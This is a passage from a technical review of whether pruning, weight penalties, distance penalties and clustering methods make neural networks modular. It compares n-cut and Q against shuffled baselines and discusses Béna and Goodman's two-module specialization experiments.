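The clearest failures are in convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues trained small ones with three convolutional layers of 64 channels each. On MNIST, pruning lowered their n-cut from 10.687 to 10.462, but the n-cut of their shuffles fell much further, from 10.673 to 10.034, so the pruned networks were less clusterable than random arrangements of their own weights. On Fashion-MNIST, the pruned networks had an n-cut of 10.377, against 10.060 for their shuffles. Dropout brought the networks closer to their shuffles, but even with dropout, no pruned network had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles.

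The way the graph represents these networks may be part of the reason. An edge between two channels stands for a filter of nine weights, and it disappears only if pruning removes all nine. If each weight had an independent 90% chance of being pruned, about 39% of the edges (0.9⁹) would disappear and 61% would remain. The graph is therefore probably much denser than 90% pruning suggests. It also has only 192 points, since it leaves out the input and the fully connected layers.

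Filan and colleagues gave these networks a version of the paired-image task with the two images in separate input channels. After pruning, the networks trained on different images came closer to their shuffles than those trained on the same images, but none of the 20 pruned networks passed the test.

They also trained a larger convolutional network, a version of VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The pruned networks passed the comparison with their shuffles only if training included dropout. With dropout, their n-cut was 6.341, well below the shuffles' 7.977. Without dropout or a penalty, the n-cut after pruning was 8.133, while the shuffles averaged 3.603. The shuffles were also far more clusterable before pruning (3.819 against 8.189), so pruning did not cause the difference.

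The example with two inputs and two outputs suggests how shuffling a trained network's weights can make it much more clusterable. The example's n-cut was much higher when the two strong weights met at one neuron (1.05) than when they did not (0.2). If training concentrates the strong connections on a few channels, they form a core that is hard to divide, and shuffling breaks it up into small groups with few links between them. An n-cut above that of the shuffles may therefore be a sign of such a core.

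Only *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports the failure in MLPs trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. With 4 groups, only one of the ten pruned networks trained without dropout had a lower n-cut than all of its 320 shuffles, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. These ten networks had a test accuracy of only 42%, but the ten trained with dropout were no more accurate, and nine of them had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles.

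The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results were similar with 4, 7 and 10 groups instead of 12, but with two groups, none of the 40 pruned MLPs was significantly clusterable. On MNIST without dropout, for example, the n-cut was 0.333 for the networks and 0.330 for the shuffles.

A likely reason is that the best way to cut a layered network in two is to separate its early layers from its late ones. These MLPs have five sets of weights, one between each pair of neighbouring layers. If the sets had equal total strength, cutting through the middle one would give an n-cut of 0.4, however the weights were arranged within it. The actual values of 0.31 to 0.33 are not far from that. A two-way split may therefore reflect the order of the layers, which shuffling doesn't change, and may miss modules that run through the layers side by side.

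### Large networks without pruning

Filan and colleagues also measured the clusterability of six large classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They did not prune these networks, and they compared each one with 100 shuffled versions of itself.

| Network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 0.41 |
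| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 0.06 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 0.03 |

Five of the six networks had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles, and Inception-V3 had a lower n-cut than all but one of its shuffles. Relative clusterability therefore does not require pruning, which is consistent with the earlier results for unpruned MLPs. The shuffles also have low n-cuts in the last rows, so these low values mostly come from the architecture. Inception-V3, for example, consists of blocks with parallel branches.

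It is unclear why these networks pass when the small convolutional networks fail. They differ in size, depth, data and training method all at once, and Filan and colleagues had only one copy of each.

### Pruned vision transformers

The closest replication so far, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), uses a different architecture. Zhang pruned DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which combines information across patches, and an MLP with one hidden layer. Zhang divided the MLP in each of the 12 blocks into 12 groups and compared it with 20 shuffles.

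The main pruning method was Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and input activity. After pruning the network in one step, Zhang trained it for two more epochs to recover accuracy. The table gives the gaps to the full shuffles and to shuffles that keep the pattern of zeros, averaged over the blocks.

| Network | Gap | Gap with pattern kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
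| Dense, original | 0.27 | – | 83.7% |
| Dense, two more epochs | 0.27 | – | 81.6% |
| 10% sparse | 0.27 | 0.33 | 81.5% |
| 30% sparse | 0.27 | 0.33 | 81.7% |
| 50% sparse | 0.35 | 0.34 | 81.6% |
| 70% sparse | 0.54 | 0.33 | 80.4% |
| 80% sparse | 0.68 | 0.36 | 76.9% |
| 90% sparse | 1.03 | 0.48 | 61.5% |

The second row is the control that the MLP experiments lacked. Two more epochs of training without pruning left the gap at 0.27, so pruning caused the increase in this network. Magnitude pruning to 70% gave a similar gap of 0.48. Zhang also examined a second transformer, DeiT-B, but tested its computation more than its weights, so the clusterability result rests mainly on one model.

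The gap did not grow until sparsity was between 30% and 50%. At 10% and 30%, keeping the pattern of zeros gave a larger gap than shuffling everything, so the pattern made the network slightly harder to divide than randomly placed zeros would have. At 70% and above, the pattern made the network easier to divide and accounted for most of the increase in the gap, which agrees with what Filan and colleagues found at 90%. These results suggest that light pruning does little for modularity.

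High sparsity also reduced accuracy much more here than in the MLPs. The network with the largest gap was about 20 points less accurate than the dense network with the same extra training. At 90% sparsity, the gap varied between blocks, from 0.22 in a later block to 1.77 in an early one.

*Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) provides weaker support. It pruned randomly wired networks that classified chest X-rays, and Q consistently rose, in one case to 0.681. But the method removed connections based on their position in the graph, not the size of their weights. Sparsity alone also raises the maximum Q of a random graph, so the increase may not reflect a modular arrangement of the remaining connections.

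### Whether such small differences matter

Statistical tests can detect differences in n-cut that have little practical meaning. The n-cuts of ResNet-34's shuffles have a standard deviation of 0.001, so the network's own n-cut is 57 standard deviations below their average. But dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the probability that an edge leads out of its group, which is 52.7% for the network and 53.1% for the shuffles.

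By the same conversion, the pruned MNIST networks score 74.0% and their shuffles 76.5%. Dropout widens the difference to 69.6% against 77.1%. A random division into 12 equal groups would score about 92%, so spectral clustering does find some structure, but most of it is also present in the shuffles. The 2020 paper describes its networks as "still rather monolithic". Filan and colleagues reached a much lower n-cut of 5.75 on MNIST, without losing accuracy, by starting from deliberately clustered weights and then pruning.

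Studying one module at a time would be hard in the pruned MNIST networks, because on average about three quarters of a group's connection strength leads to other groups. Even in the pruned VGGs with dropout, where the gap between the networks and their shuffled versions was much larger, the share is 53%, compared with 66% in the shuffled versions.

A very small part of the network can also account for a difference of a few tenths, because n-cut gives every group the same weight regardless of size. In the pruned MNIST networks, each of the 12 groups adds 0.74 to the n-cut on average. If one group were a handful of neurons with almost no outside connections, it would add close to zero, and the n-cut would fall by about 0.7, more than twice the gap between these networks and their shuffles.

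Zhang found that pruning creates more small groups. Groups with less than 1% of a block's neurons made up 20% of all groups in the dense transformer and 41% at 70% sparsity, although together they never held more than 1.5% of the neurons. Some of the increase in the gap up to 70% sparsity could therefore come from these small groups. But at 90% sparsity their share was no higher (40%) and the gap had nearly doubled, so they are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

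## L1, L2 and penalties aimed at structure

Magnitude pruning removes weights that are already small, while a penalty on weights acts throughout training. In the linear copying example, the L1 penalty was lowest when the network kept its two inputs separate. However, Filan and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with L1 are mostly not more clusterable than those trained without it.

### L1 makes image classifiers less clusterable than their shuffles

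They added an L1 penalty with λ = 0.00005 to the same kinds of networks they had pruned without one, and trained five networks in each setting. The table gives the average n-cut of the networks, then the average for their shuffles.

| Trained with L1 | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 9.06 / 6.50 | 10.063 / 2.72 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 8.41 / 7.21 | 9.94 / 4.59 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.31 / 5.30 | 9.31 / 3.05 |
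| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 9.98 / 7.49 | 10.28 / 8.62 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5.294 / 2.074 | 4.701 / 0.741 |
| MLP, polynomials | 9.210 / 9.278 | 6.665 / 8.468 |

In the MNIST MLPs, L1 lowered the n-cut before pruning from 10.024 to 9.06, so absolute clusterability rose. But the shuffles had a lower n-cut of 6.50. Pruning then raised the networks' n-cut to 10.063, although it had lowered the n-cut of the MLPs trained without a penalty. In the pruned L1 networks, about 84% of a group's connection strength leads to other groups, compared with 23% in their shuffles. The networks still classified 98.1% of the test images correctly. None of the 25 image classifiers trained with L1 had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, before or after pruning.

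The likely reason, which the experiments did not test, is that L1 leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. In a working network, the large weights have to form paths from the inputs to the outputs. A strong connection into a neuron with no strong connection out contributes little to the output, so the penalty tends to remove it. The strong weights therefore collect on a limited number of neurons and form a core that shuffling breaks up, like the one suggested earlier for VGG-16.

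A rough calculation shows that this can push the n-cut close to zero. The MLPs have 1,818 neurons, including inputs and outputs, and about 40,000 weights after pruning. Suppose about 1,800 of those weights carry nearly all the strength. A random graph with that many points and edges has about 33 pairs of points joined only to each other. Each pair would make a group that adds almost nothing to the n-cut. The clustering algorithm needs only eleven of these pairs, with the rest of the network as the twelfth group, to get such a low n-cut. The shuffles can therefore score very well without containing anything one would want to call a module.

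One weakness of the shuffle baseline is that it preserves the sizes of the weights but not the paths a network needs to work. This hardly matters when the weights are fairly even. When a few weights dominate, the shuffled networks split into nearly disconnected parts, which a working network could not do, so a network that fails the comparison may still be modular. A fairer baseline would rearrange the connections while keeping each neuron's total connection strength the same. The chance term in Q does something similar, since it depends on the neurons' degrees.

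The baseline is only part of the problem, because L1 also made the pruned MNIST MLPs harder to divide. Their n-cut was higher (10.063) than that of pruned MLPs trained without a penalty (8.880), and this comparison doesn't involve shuffles.

Absolute clusterability can mislead too. The pruned VGG-16 networks trained with L1 had an n-cut of 4.701, compared with 6.341 for those trained with dropout, so by that measure alone they would be more modular. But the dropout networks had a lower n-cut than their shuffles, while the shuffles of the L1 networks had an n-cut of only 0.741. L1 had made the weights so uneven that almost any other arrangement of them would have been easier to divide than the one training produced.

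The exception is the polynomial task, in which a network receives two numbers and computes 512 polynomials from them. After pruning, all five L1 networks had lower n-cuts than all of their shuffles, with an average gap of 1.80, compared with 1.29 without a penalty.

This may be because the inputs are the variables themselves, as in the copying example, whereas a pixel is rarely a meaningful variable. The number of outputs may also matter. Each of the eight terms that contain x or y appears in 256 polynomials, so even a network with a single neuron for each term would need 2,048 connections to its outputs. L1 can't concentrate the strength on a handful of weights without making the network fail the task, so the shuffles stayed at 8.468 instead of collapsing.

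L1 also made these networks much less accurate. Their test loss after pruning was 0.192, eight times that of the networks without a penalty (0.024). Some of the extra clusterability may come from their failure to learn parts of the task. L1 also had little effect by itself. Before pruning, the gap was only 0.07, and two of the five networks failed the comparison.

### L2 has no consistent effect

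The results with an L2 penalty of the same strength are harder to explain.

| Trained with L2 | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 9.639 / 9.387 | 8.335 / 8.599 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 9.468 / 9.185 | 8.524 / 8.746 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 8.050 / 10.252 | 10.754 / 9.764 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 9.303 / 10.578 | 10.445 / 9.976 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 8.548 / 2.104 | 8.701 / 1.730 |
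| MLP, polynomials | 8.115 / 9.867 | 8.438 / 9.800 |

In the MLPs trained on images, the average n-cut was above that of the shuffles before pruning and below it afterwards. The small convolutional networks showed the reverse. All ten had lower n-cuts than all of their shuffles before pruning, but none did afterwards. Neither L1 nor dropout had achieved the unpruned result in these networks. VGG-16 fell far short of this both before and after pruning. When training combined L2 with dropout, the pruned VGGs had an n-cut of 6.135, against 7.994 for their shuffles, but dropout alone had already given 6.341 against 7.977.

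The MLP figures also come from a selected set of networks. Some networks trained with L2 had n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues thought these scores did not reflect the bulk of the network, so they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. That is reasonable, but it makes the comparison with the shuffles less even. If shuffles with tiny disconnected groups stayed in the baseline while trained networks with them were replaced, the trained networks would look less clusterable than they were.

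It may seem odd that L2 can disconnect neurons when it rarely makes a weight zero. The earlier calculation considered one weight on its own, but a signal that passes through a neuron depends on a product of weights. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v, and the task alone would make their product equal to a positive number a. The loss with the penalty is

½(uv − a)² + λ(u² + v²)

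For a given product uv, the penalty is lowest when u and v are equal. It is then 2λuv, which is an L1 penalty on the product. If a is 2λ or less, both weights go to zero, and otherwise the product is a − 2λ. L2 can therefore switch off whole neurons, even though it spreads the strength evenly over the weights of the neurons that remain. This could leave a few nearly dead neurons with only faint links to the rest of the network, which would explain the near-zero n-cuts. It does not explain why pruning has opposite effects in MLPs and convolutional networks.

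### Making long connections cost more

L1 charges the same for every connection, whichever neurons it joins. In brains, long connections cost more than short ones. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, used this idea in a method called brain-inspired modular training. They place the neurons of each layer along a line, with the layers stacked above one another, and add to the loss

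λ Σ d|w|, where d = A·|x − x′| + y

Here x and x′ are the positions of the two neurons along their layers, from 0 to 1, and y is the distance between layers. Biases have a penalty of λy|b|. The constant A sets how much the distance between positions matters, and A = 0 leaves a plain L1 penalty. The formula-learning experiments used A = 2 and y = 0.1. A connection between neurons at the same position in adjacent layers then has a d of 0.1, and one between opposite ends has a d of 2.1, so a weight of the same size is penalized 21 times as much on the longer connection. This raises the L1 threshold for long connections, which must lower the loss far more than short ones to survive.

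Gradient descent can leave two closely linked neurons at opposite ends of their layers, because neither can move past the neurons in between. The method therefore also swaps neurons:

1. Every 200 training steps, the program scores each neuron by the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. It selects the neurons with the highest scores in each layer (six in the formula experiments).
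3. For each of these, it finds the neuron in the same layer whose exchange with it would lower the penalty most, and swaps the two along with all their weights.

A swap changes neither the network's function nor its graph, so it has no immediate effect on n-cut or Q. It can affect them only later, because the penalty then acts on different distances and removes different connections.

Liu and colleagues compared the full method with plain L1 on a task with four inputs and two outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. A natural solution computes the two products separately and then adds or subtracts them. The full method produced two parallel modules. Its test loss was lower than that of plain L1 but slightly higher than with no penalty. Plain L1 gave a fairly sparse network that Liu and colleagues describe as neither modular nor as sparse as it could be. When they set small weights to zero after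 training, the networks with a distance penalty needed fewer weights than the L1 network to keep their accuracy. Only the distance term and the swaps differ between the full method and plain L1, so the comparison is clean, but it covers one small task, and they judged modularity by looking at drawings of the networks.

The drawings do show some structure that matches the task. When two outputs depended on different pairs of inputs, the network split into two separate parts. For the outputs x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², the network computed each square once and shared it, as one would expect from a penalty on connections when sub-tasks overlap. Performance fell by different amounts across tasks. Accuracy on MNIST dropped from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the loss on a formula for the distance between two points rose from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

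In another experiment, an MLP learned to add two numbers modulo 59 with perfect accuracy. It developed three parallel modules that were clearly separate in structure but all worked on the same task. Removing one of them lowered accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which one it was. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting, in which the modules correct one another's errors. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights led to a noticeably different network.

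### Recurrent networks laid out in space

The same method works for recurrent networks. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, placed 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid and trained the network on 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. They applied a plain L1 penalty to all weights and biases, and a second L1 penalty, weighted by distance, to the connections between hidden neurons. About 100 neurons remained important after training.

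They grouped these neurons by how much their activity varied in each task, then checked whether neurons with similar functions were close together on the grid. They measured the share of neurons with no neighbour from their own functional group and how far each group spread out. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. On both measures, networks trained with the distance penalty were clearly outside the range of the shuffles, while networks trained with plain L1 or no penalty were within it.

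This result shows that the distance penalty brings neurons with similar functions together in space. It doesn't show whether L1 alone creates modules in the graph, because plain L1 takes no account of where neurons sit on the grid. An L1 network would almost certainly fail this test even if it consisted of completely separate modules, since the neurons of each module would be scattered over the grid. Liu and colleagues point out that nothing encourages such networks to place similar neurons together.

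The 20 tasks are also easy enough that a network can solve them with no hidden connections except from each neuron to itself. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 84 harder tasks and found similar clustering in space. The distance penalty seems to do little harm to the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. On the 20 tasks, the trade-off was better than with plain L1 when the neurons lay on a grid, and about equal when they lay on a line. It was also about equal on the harder tasks.

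Spatially embedded recurrent networks, which Achterberg and colleagues described in 2023, provide a comparison that does use the graph. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, trained networks of this type with 100 hidden neurons at fixed positions in a box of 5 × 5 × 4. The two penalties they compared were

Plain L1: γ Σ |w|

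Spatially embedded: γ Σ |w| · d · c

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty, d is the straight-line distance between two neurons, and c is their communicability, which is high when many strong routes connect them, directly or through other neurons. The networks had to remember a location on a small grid and then choose which of two options was closer to it. Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with each penalty, at increasing values of γ, and present the ones that chose correctly more than 90% of the time. They also used each penalty to train 100 networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses, to recognize spoken digits.

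In both experiments, Q rose during training under both penalties, and it rose further in the spatially embedded networks. So plain L1 is associated with higher Q in these recurrent networks. But sparser random graphs also have a higher best Q, and without a comparison with shuffled weights, we can't tell how much of the rise reflects the arrangement of the weights.

The extra Q of the spatial networks needs a baseline as well, because short connections alone produce a high Q. Suppose each neuron in the 5 × 5 × 4 box connects only to its nearest neighbours, all with equal strength. Cutting the box into eight blocks leaves 170 of the 235 connections inside blocks. About 14% of all connections would fall inside blocks by chance, so Q is about 0.59. Yet the network is a uniform lattice with no natural boundaries, and the cuts could go elsewhere with almost the same result. Showing that a spatial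 network is more modular than short connections alone would make it requires a comparison with random networks whose connections are equally short.

Sheeran and colleagues found that L1 and the spatial penalty produce different kinds of networks. They measured the entropy of the weights, which is high when strength is spread evenly over many connections and low when a few connections dominate. Spatial networks with higher Q had lower entropy, whereas L1 networks with high Q had high entropy. They conclude that L1 allows many modular arrangements and that the spatial penalty allows fewer. Distance seems to be the main reason for the difference, since networks with a distance penalty but no communicability term had the lowest entropy.

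The influence of distance weakened as training went on. The correlation between a connection's length and its share of the total strength was −0.43 halfway through and −0.28 at the end. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes a similar sequence in recurrent networks arranged like the regions of a human brain. Geometry shaped the connections first, and the networks lost some of that structure as they learned the task. At least in these networks, the spatial arrangement and the task favor somewhat different connections.

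*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends distance penalties beyond supervised tasks to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. It also presents methods for extracting the modules and working out what each module does.

### Penalizing links between clusters

A more direct way to get clusters is to penalize the lack of them. The n-cut itself is awkward to use, because it depends on a division into groups that can change abruptly during training. Filan and colleagues instead penalized eigenvalues of the matrix behind spectral clustering. If a graph consists of k separate pieces, the k smallest eigenvalues are all zero. If the pieces are almost separate, these eigenvalues are small. The smallest is always zero, and the second is the lowest value of

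Σ W(i,j)(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ dᵢxᵢ²

where W(i,j) is the strength of the edge between neurons i and j, dᵢ is the degree of neuron i, and the numbers xᵢ must average to zero when weighted by degree. The first sum runs over edges and the second over neurons. The value is low if neurons can be given different numbers while strong edges join only neurons with similar ones. For the earlier example with two inputs and two outputs, the best choice is +1 for A and C and −1 for B and D. Only the two weak edges join neurons with different numbers, so the eigenvalue is (2 × 0.1 × 4)/4 = 0.2, the same as the n-cut.

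Unlike the n-cut, this eigenvalue has a gradient. In the example, strengthening one of the crossed connections raises the eigenvalue at a rate of 0.9, while strengthening a straight one lowers it at a rate of 0.1. Training with the penalty therefore weakens connections between the groups and slightly strengthens those inside them. Rescaling the neurons alone could also lower the penalty. To prevent this, each hidden neuron was first rescaled so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias add up to 2, and its outgoing weights were adjusted to match.

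The experiment used MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, partly because the eigenvalues took a long time to compute. Ten networks were trained with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, and ten without.

| Training | n-cut of networks | n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, before pruning | 10.020 | 10.035 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
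| No penalty, after pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, before pruning | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Penalty, after pruning | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

After pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut of the networks by 1.60 and that of their shuffles by 1.12. Only about 30% of the drop therefore came from how the weights were arranged, so even a penalty aimed at clustering worked largely by making the weights more uneven. Before pruning, the penalized networks were on average less clusterable than their shuffles. Among the pruned networks, the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4% with the penalty, a loss of accuracy that Filan and colleagues describe as small.

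Their other method changes only the starting weights. Before training, they randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. Together, these factors leave the average size of the weights in a layer unchanged.

| Clusterable start | n-cut of networks | n-cut of shuffles | Gap |
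|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST, before pruning | 8.718 | 10.065 | 1.35 |
| MLP, MNIST, after pruning | 5.750 | 9.200 | 3.45 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST, before pruning | 8.746 | 10.022 | 1.28 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST, after pruning | 6.265 | 9.065 | 2.80 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, before pruning | 10.528 | 10.658 | 0.13 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, after pruning | 10.148 | 10.001 | −0.15 |

In MLPs this worked far better than the eigenvalue penalty and did not reduce accuracy. It had little effect in convolutional networks. Before pruning, the small convolutional networks had lower n-cuts than all of their shuffles, but after pruning none did on either dataset. VGG-16 failed this test both before and after pruning. The convolutional networks also started with weaker clusters, with factors of 0.8 and 2.8 instead of 0.6 and 4.6, so it is unclear whether the architecture or the weaker initial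 clusters limited the effect.

The tags were assigned at random, without regard to digits or clothes. A network can therefore be far more clusterable than its shuffled versions even when its groups are arbitrary. Training may have given those groups separate functions, but the n-cut does not measure this.

Later work tests this more directly. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, found that networks trained in the usual way were hard to split into clusters, so they added a penalty that discourages clusters from interacting. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the clusters then contained different, smaller circuits for different classes, where a circuit is a set of neurons and connections sufficient for one behaviour. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*,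 developed the approach further and again found smaller, separate circuits. The penalty directly discourages links between clusters, so having few of them is expected. The separation of the circuits is more informative, because a network could also meet the penalty by repeating the same computation in every cluster.

### How much sparsity contributes

Comparing ordinary and clustered starting weights separates the effect of sparsity from that of grouping. Filan and colleagues pruned MNIST MLPs with both kinds of starting weights, and the two groups reached the same sparsity and nearly the same accuracy. After pruning, the gap between the networks and their shuffled versions was 0.30 with ordinary starting weights and 3.45 with clustered ones. More than nine tenths of the larger gap is therefore due to the initial grouping, or to its combination with pruning.

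In these networks, sparsity greatly sharpened groups that already existed but did little to create them. Pruning widened the gap by 0.16 in the networks with an ordinary start and by 2.10 in those with a clustered start. In the clustered networks, the weights between groups started out smaller, so pruning probably removed more of them.

No such calculation is possible for distance penalties, because the experiments with them lack a baseline that accounts for both sparsity and short connections. Comparisons with plain L1 suggest that penalizing distance raises Q considerably and makes modular structure much easier to see in drawings of small networks. But a distance penalty is not always necessary for modularity. In the evolution experiments of Clune and colleagues, penalizing the number of connections produced similar modularity to penalizing their length. *Modular connectivity in neural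 networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* reports modular solutions without distances or explicit pruning, using either noise that grows with activity or a penalty with an equivalent effect.

In both of those cases, the task had separate parts, each with its own inputs. The polynomial task, the only case where L1 increased relative clusterability, also gave the network the relevant variables directly. The image classifiers that Filan and colleagues trained had to compute their variables from pixels. Among those classifiers, the largest gaps in clusterability between pruned networks and their shuffled versions occurred with dropout or with groups that the researchers had put in at the start.

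## Limited connections and limited neurons in two-part networks

Béna and Goodman tested directly whether structural modules come to do different jobs. They built networks out of two parts, controlled how many connections joined them, and measured what each part did after training. They posted a preprint in 2021 and published the final version in *Nature Communications* in January 2025.

### Two modules that need to share one bit

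Each module is a small recurrent network of n neurons, all connected to one another. Only a fraction p of the n² possible connections between the modules exists in each direction. In the basic version, each module receives its own picture of a handwritten digit from MNIST and has its own outputs. The network runs for two to five time steps, usually with the same pictures throughout.

The network must output the first digit if both digits are even or both are odd, and the second digit otherwise. Suppose the first module receives a 0 and the second a 3. One is even and the other odd, so the answer is 3. The second module can identify the 3 from its own picture, but it can't tell from that picture alone that 3 is the answer, because if the first digit had been a 5, the answer would have been 5. It needs one bit from the first module, indicating whether the first digit is even or odd. After receiving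 "even", the second module can produce a strong output for 3, while the first, after receiving "odd", keeps its outputs weak. The network's answer is the digit with the largest output value in either module.

This rule slightly favours the second digit. In one trial out of ten, the digits are equal and the answer matches both, so the second digit is correct 60% of the time and the first 50%. To balance this, Béna and Goodman also trained the networks on the opposite rule, under which the answer to the example is 0.

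A modular network can therefore solve the task with very little communication between its modules. But with enough connections, a module can still receive the full identity of the other digit.

The structural modularity of these networks follows directly from p. The modules contain 2n² connections, and another 2pn² run between them, so the share inside modules is 1/(1 + p). Chance would put half of the connections inside, which gives

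Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

With 25 neurons per module, the size in the main experiment, there are 625 possible connections each way.

| Connections each way | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 208 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

### Three measures of specialization

Béna and Goodman measured how strongly each module was linked to each digit in three ways:

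- **Probing.** They froze the trained network and trained a second network to name one of the digits from the output of a single module. If the module is specialized, this works well for one digit and badly for the other.
- **Ablation.** They froze the network and trained a new readout to name the digits from both modules together. Then they switched off one module and recorded how much worse the readout became at each digit.
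- **Correlation.** They compared a module's activity on pairs of trials that had one digit in common but not the other. If the activity is more alike on these pairs than on pairs of trials in general, it depends on the shared digit.

Each measure gives a value M for a module and a digit. To put the measures on the same scale, they subtracted the value b that M would have if there were no link, and divided by the largest possible gain:

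normalized value = (M − b)/(1 − b)

For probing and ablation, b is 0.1, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. For correlation, b is the average correlation over all pairs of trials. A module's score is its normalized value for the first digit minus that for the second. The network's score is half the absolute difference between its two modules' scores.

Suppose a probe of the first module identifies the first digit correctly 91% of the time and the second 37% of the time. The normalized values are 0.9 and 0.3, so the module scores 0.6. If the second module has the two values reversed, it scores −0.6, and the network scores 0.6. A network scores 0 if both modules carry both digits equally well. It also scores 0 if one module carries both digits and the other carries neither, so we can't tell from a low score how the network divides the work between its modules.

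### Specialization rises only near the maximum of Q

All three measures were still low when Q was above 0.4, and they rose sharply only near its maximum of 0.5.

Part of this sharpness comes from the scale of Q. When p is small, Q is roughly 0.5 − p, so going from 69 connections to one raises Q by only about 0.1. The last fifth of the scale therefore covers a large change in how much information the modules can exchange. Béna and Goodman point out that the relationship is clearer when they plot specialization against the logarithm of p. They also acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity.

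The same Q may also correspond to different amounts of specialization in networks of different sizes. Q depends on the fraction of connections that run between the modules, but the amount of information the modules can exchange depends more on the number of those connections. With 100 connections in each direction, two modules of 100 neurons have a Q of 0.49, while two modules of 25 neurons have a Q of 0.36.

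It is also unclear how meaningful the highest levels of specialization are. When each module receives only its own digit, information about the other digit can reach it only through the connections between modules. Without those connections, the modules would be perfectly specialized regardless of training. So in this version of the experiment, sparsity mainly preserves specialization by limiting communication between modules, rather than creating it.

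The accuracy of the sparsest networks supports this reading. In the supplement to the 2024 preprint, Béna and Goodman report that these networks were correct on only about 60% of trials, which they describe as slightly above chance. A network that recognized both digits perfectly and picked one at random would be right 55% of the time. The most specialized networks therefore seem to have made little use of the one bit their two parts needed to share. With more connections, accuracy rose but specialization fell.

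### When both modules receive both digits

In the more demanding test, both modules received both pictures, so neither depended on the other for information and either could in principle solve the whole task alone. Specialization still appeared, but it was weaker and depended mainly on the number of neurons in each module. With separate inputs, the number of connections between the modules had been the main factor.

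Module size matters because identifying both digits takes more capacity than identifying one. A module that handles the whole task has to distinguish 100 combinations of digits, while a specialized module has to distinguish only 20, because it needs just its own digit and whether the other is even or odd. This reduction gives no advantage when the modules have neurons to spare, and both can then learn both digits. Béna and Goodman found that modules specialized once they were too small for one of them to identify both digits.

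The image classifiers that Filan and colleagues pruned resemble this version more than the one with separate inputs, because every neuron in their first layer could receive the whole image. They also had 256 neurons per layer for a fairly easy task. If the small networks' results carry over, removing connections from such a classifier would make its parts specialize only if it also left them short of capacity. Heavy pruning may have that effect, since it reduces what each neuron can compute, but the two-module experiments varied only the connections between modules and the number of neurons.

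### Correlated digits and different kinds of picture

In the main experiment, the two digits were independent. Béna and Goodman also trained networks on data in which the digits were equal more often than chance. Strong correlation prevented specialization, which they attribute to one digit already providing a lot of information about the other.

The specialization measure could account for some of this effect. If the probe were trained and tested on trials in which the two digits are equal 70% of the time, a module that encodes only its own digit would let the probe identify the other digit with at least 70% accuracy, by giving the same answer for both. The normalized value for the other digit would be at least 0.67, so the network could score no more than 0.33 even if each module encoded only its own digit.

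Dorrell and colleagues found that separate neurons can encode correlated variables as long as the data include the extreme combinations. The two findings are compatible because making equal digits more common also makes every other combination rarer.

Specialization was stronger when the pictures showed letters instead of digits and the two modules received letters from different parts of the alphabet. Learning to recognize one set of letters helps a module less in recognizing the other, so doing both jobs takes more capacity. Béna and Goodman expect the same when a network combines different senses, such as sight and hearing.

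### Competition for the output

A shared readout, which takes its input from both modules, led to more specialization than separate readouts, and did so without extreme limits on connections or neurons. Adding a five-neuron bottleneck before the readout also increased specialization, possibly because a narrow bottleneck limits what the output layer can compute, so the modules have to do most of the computation.

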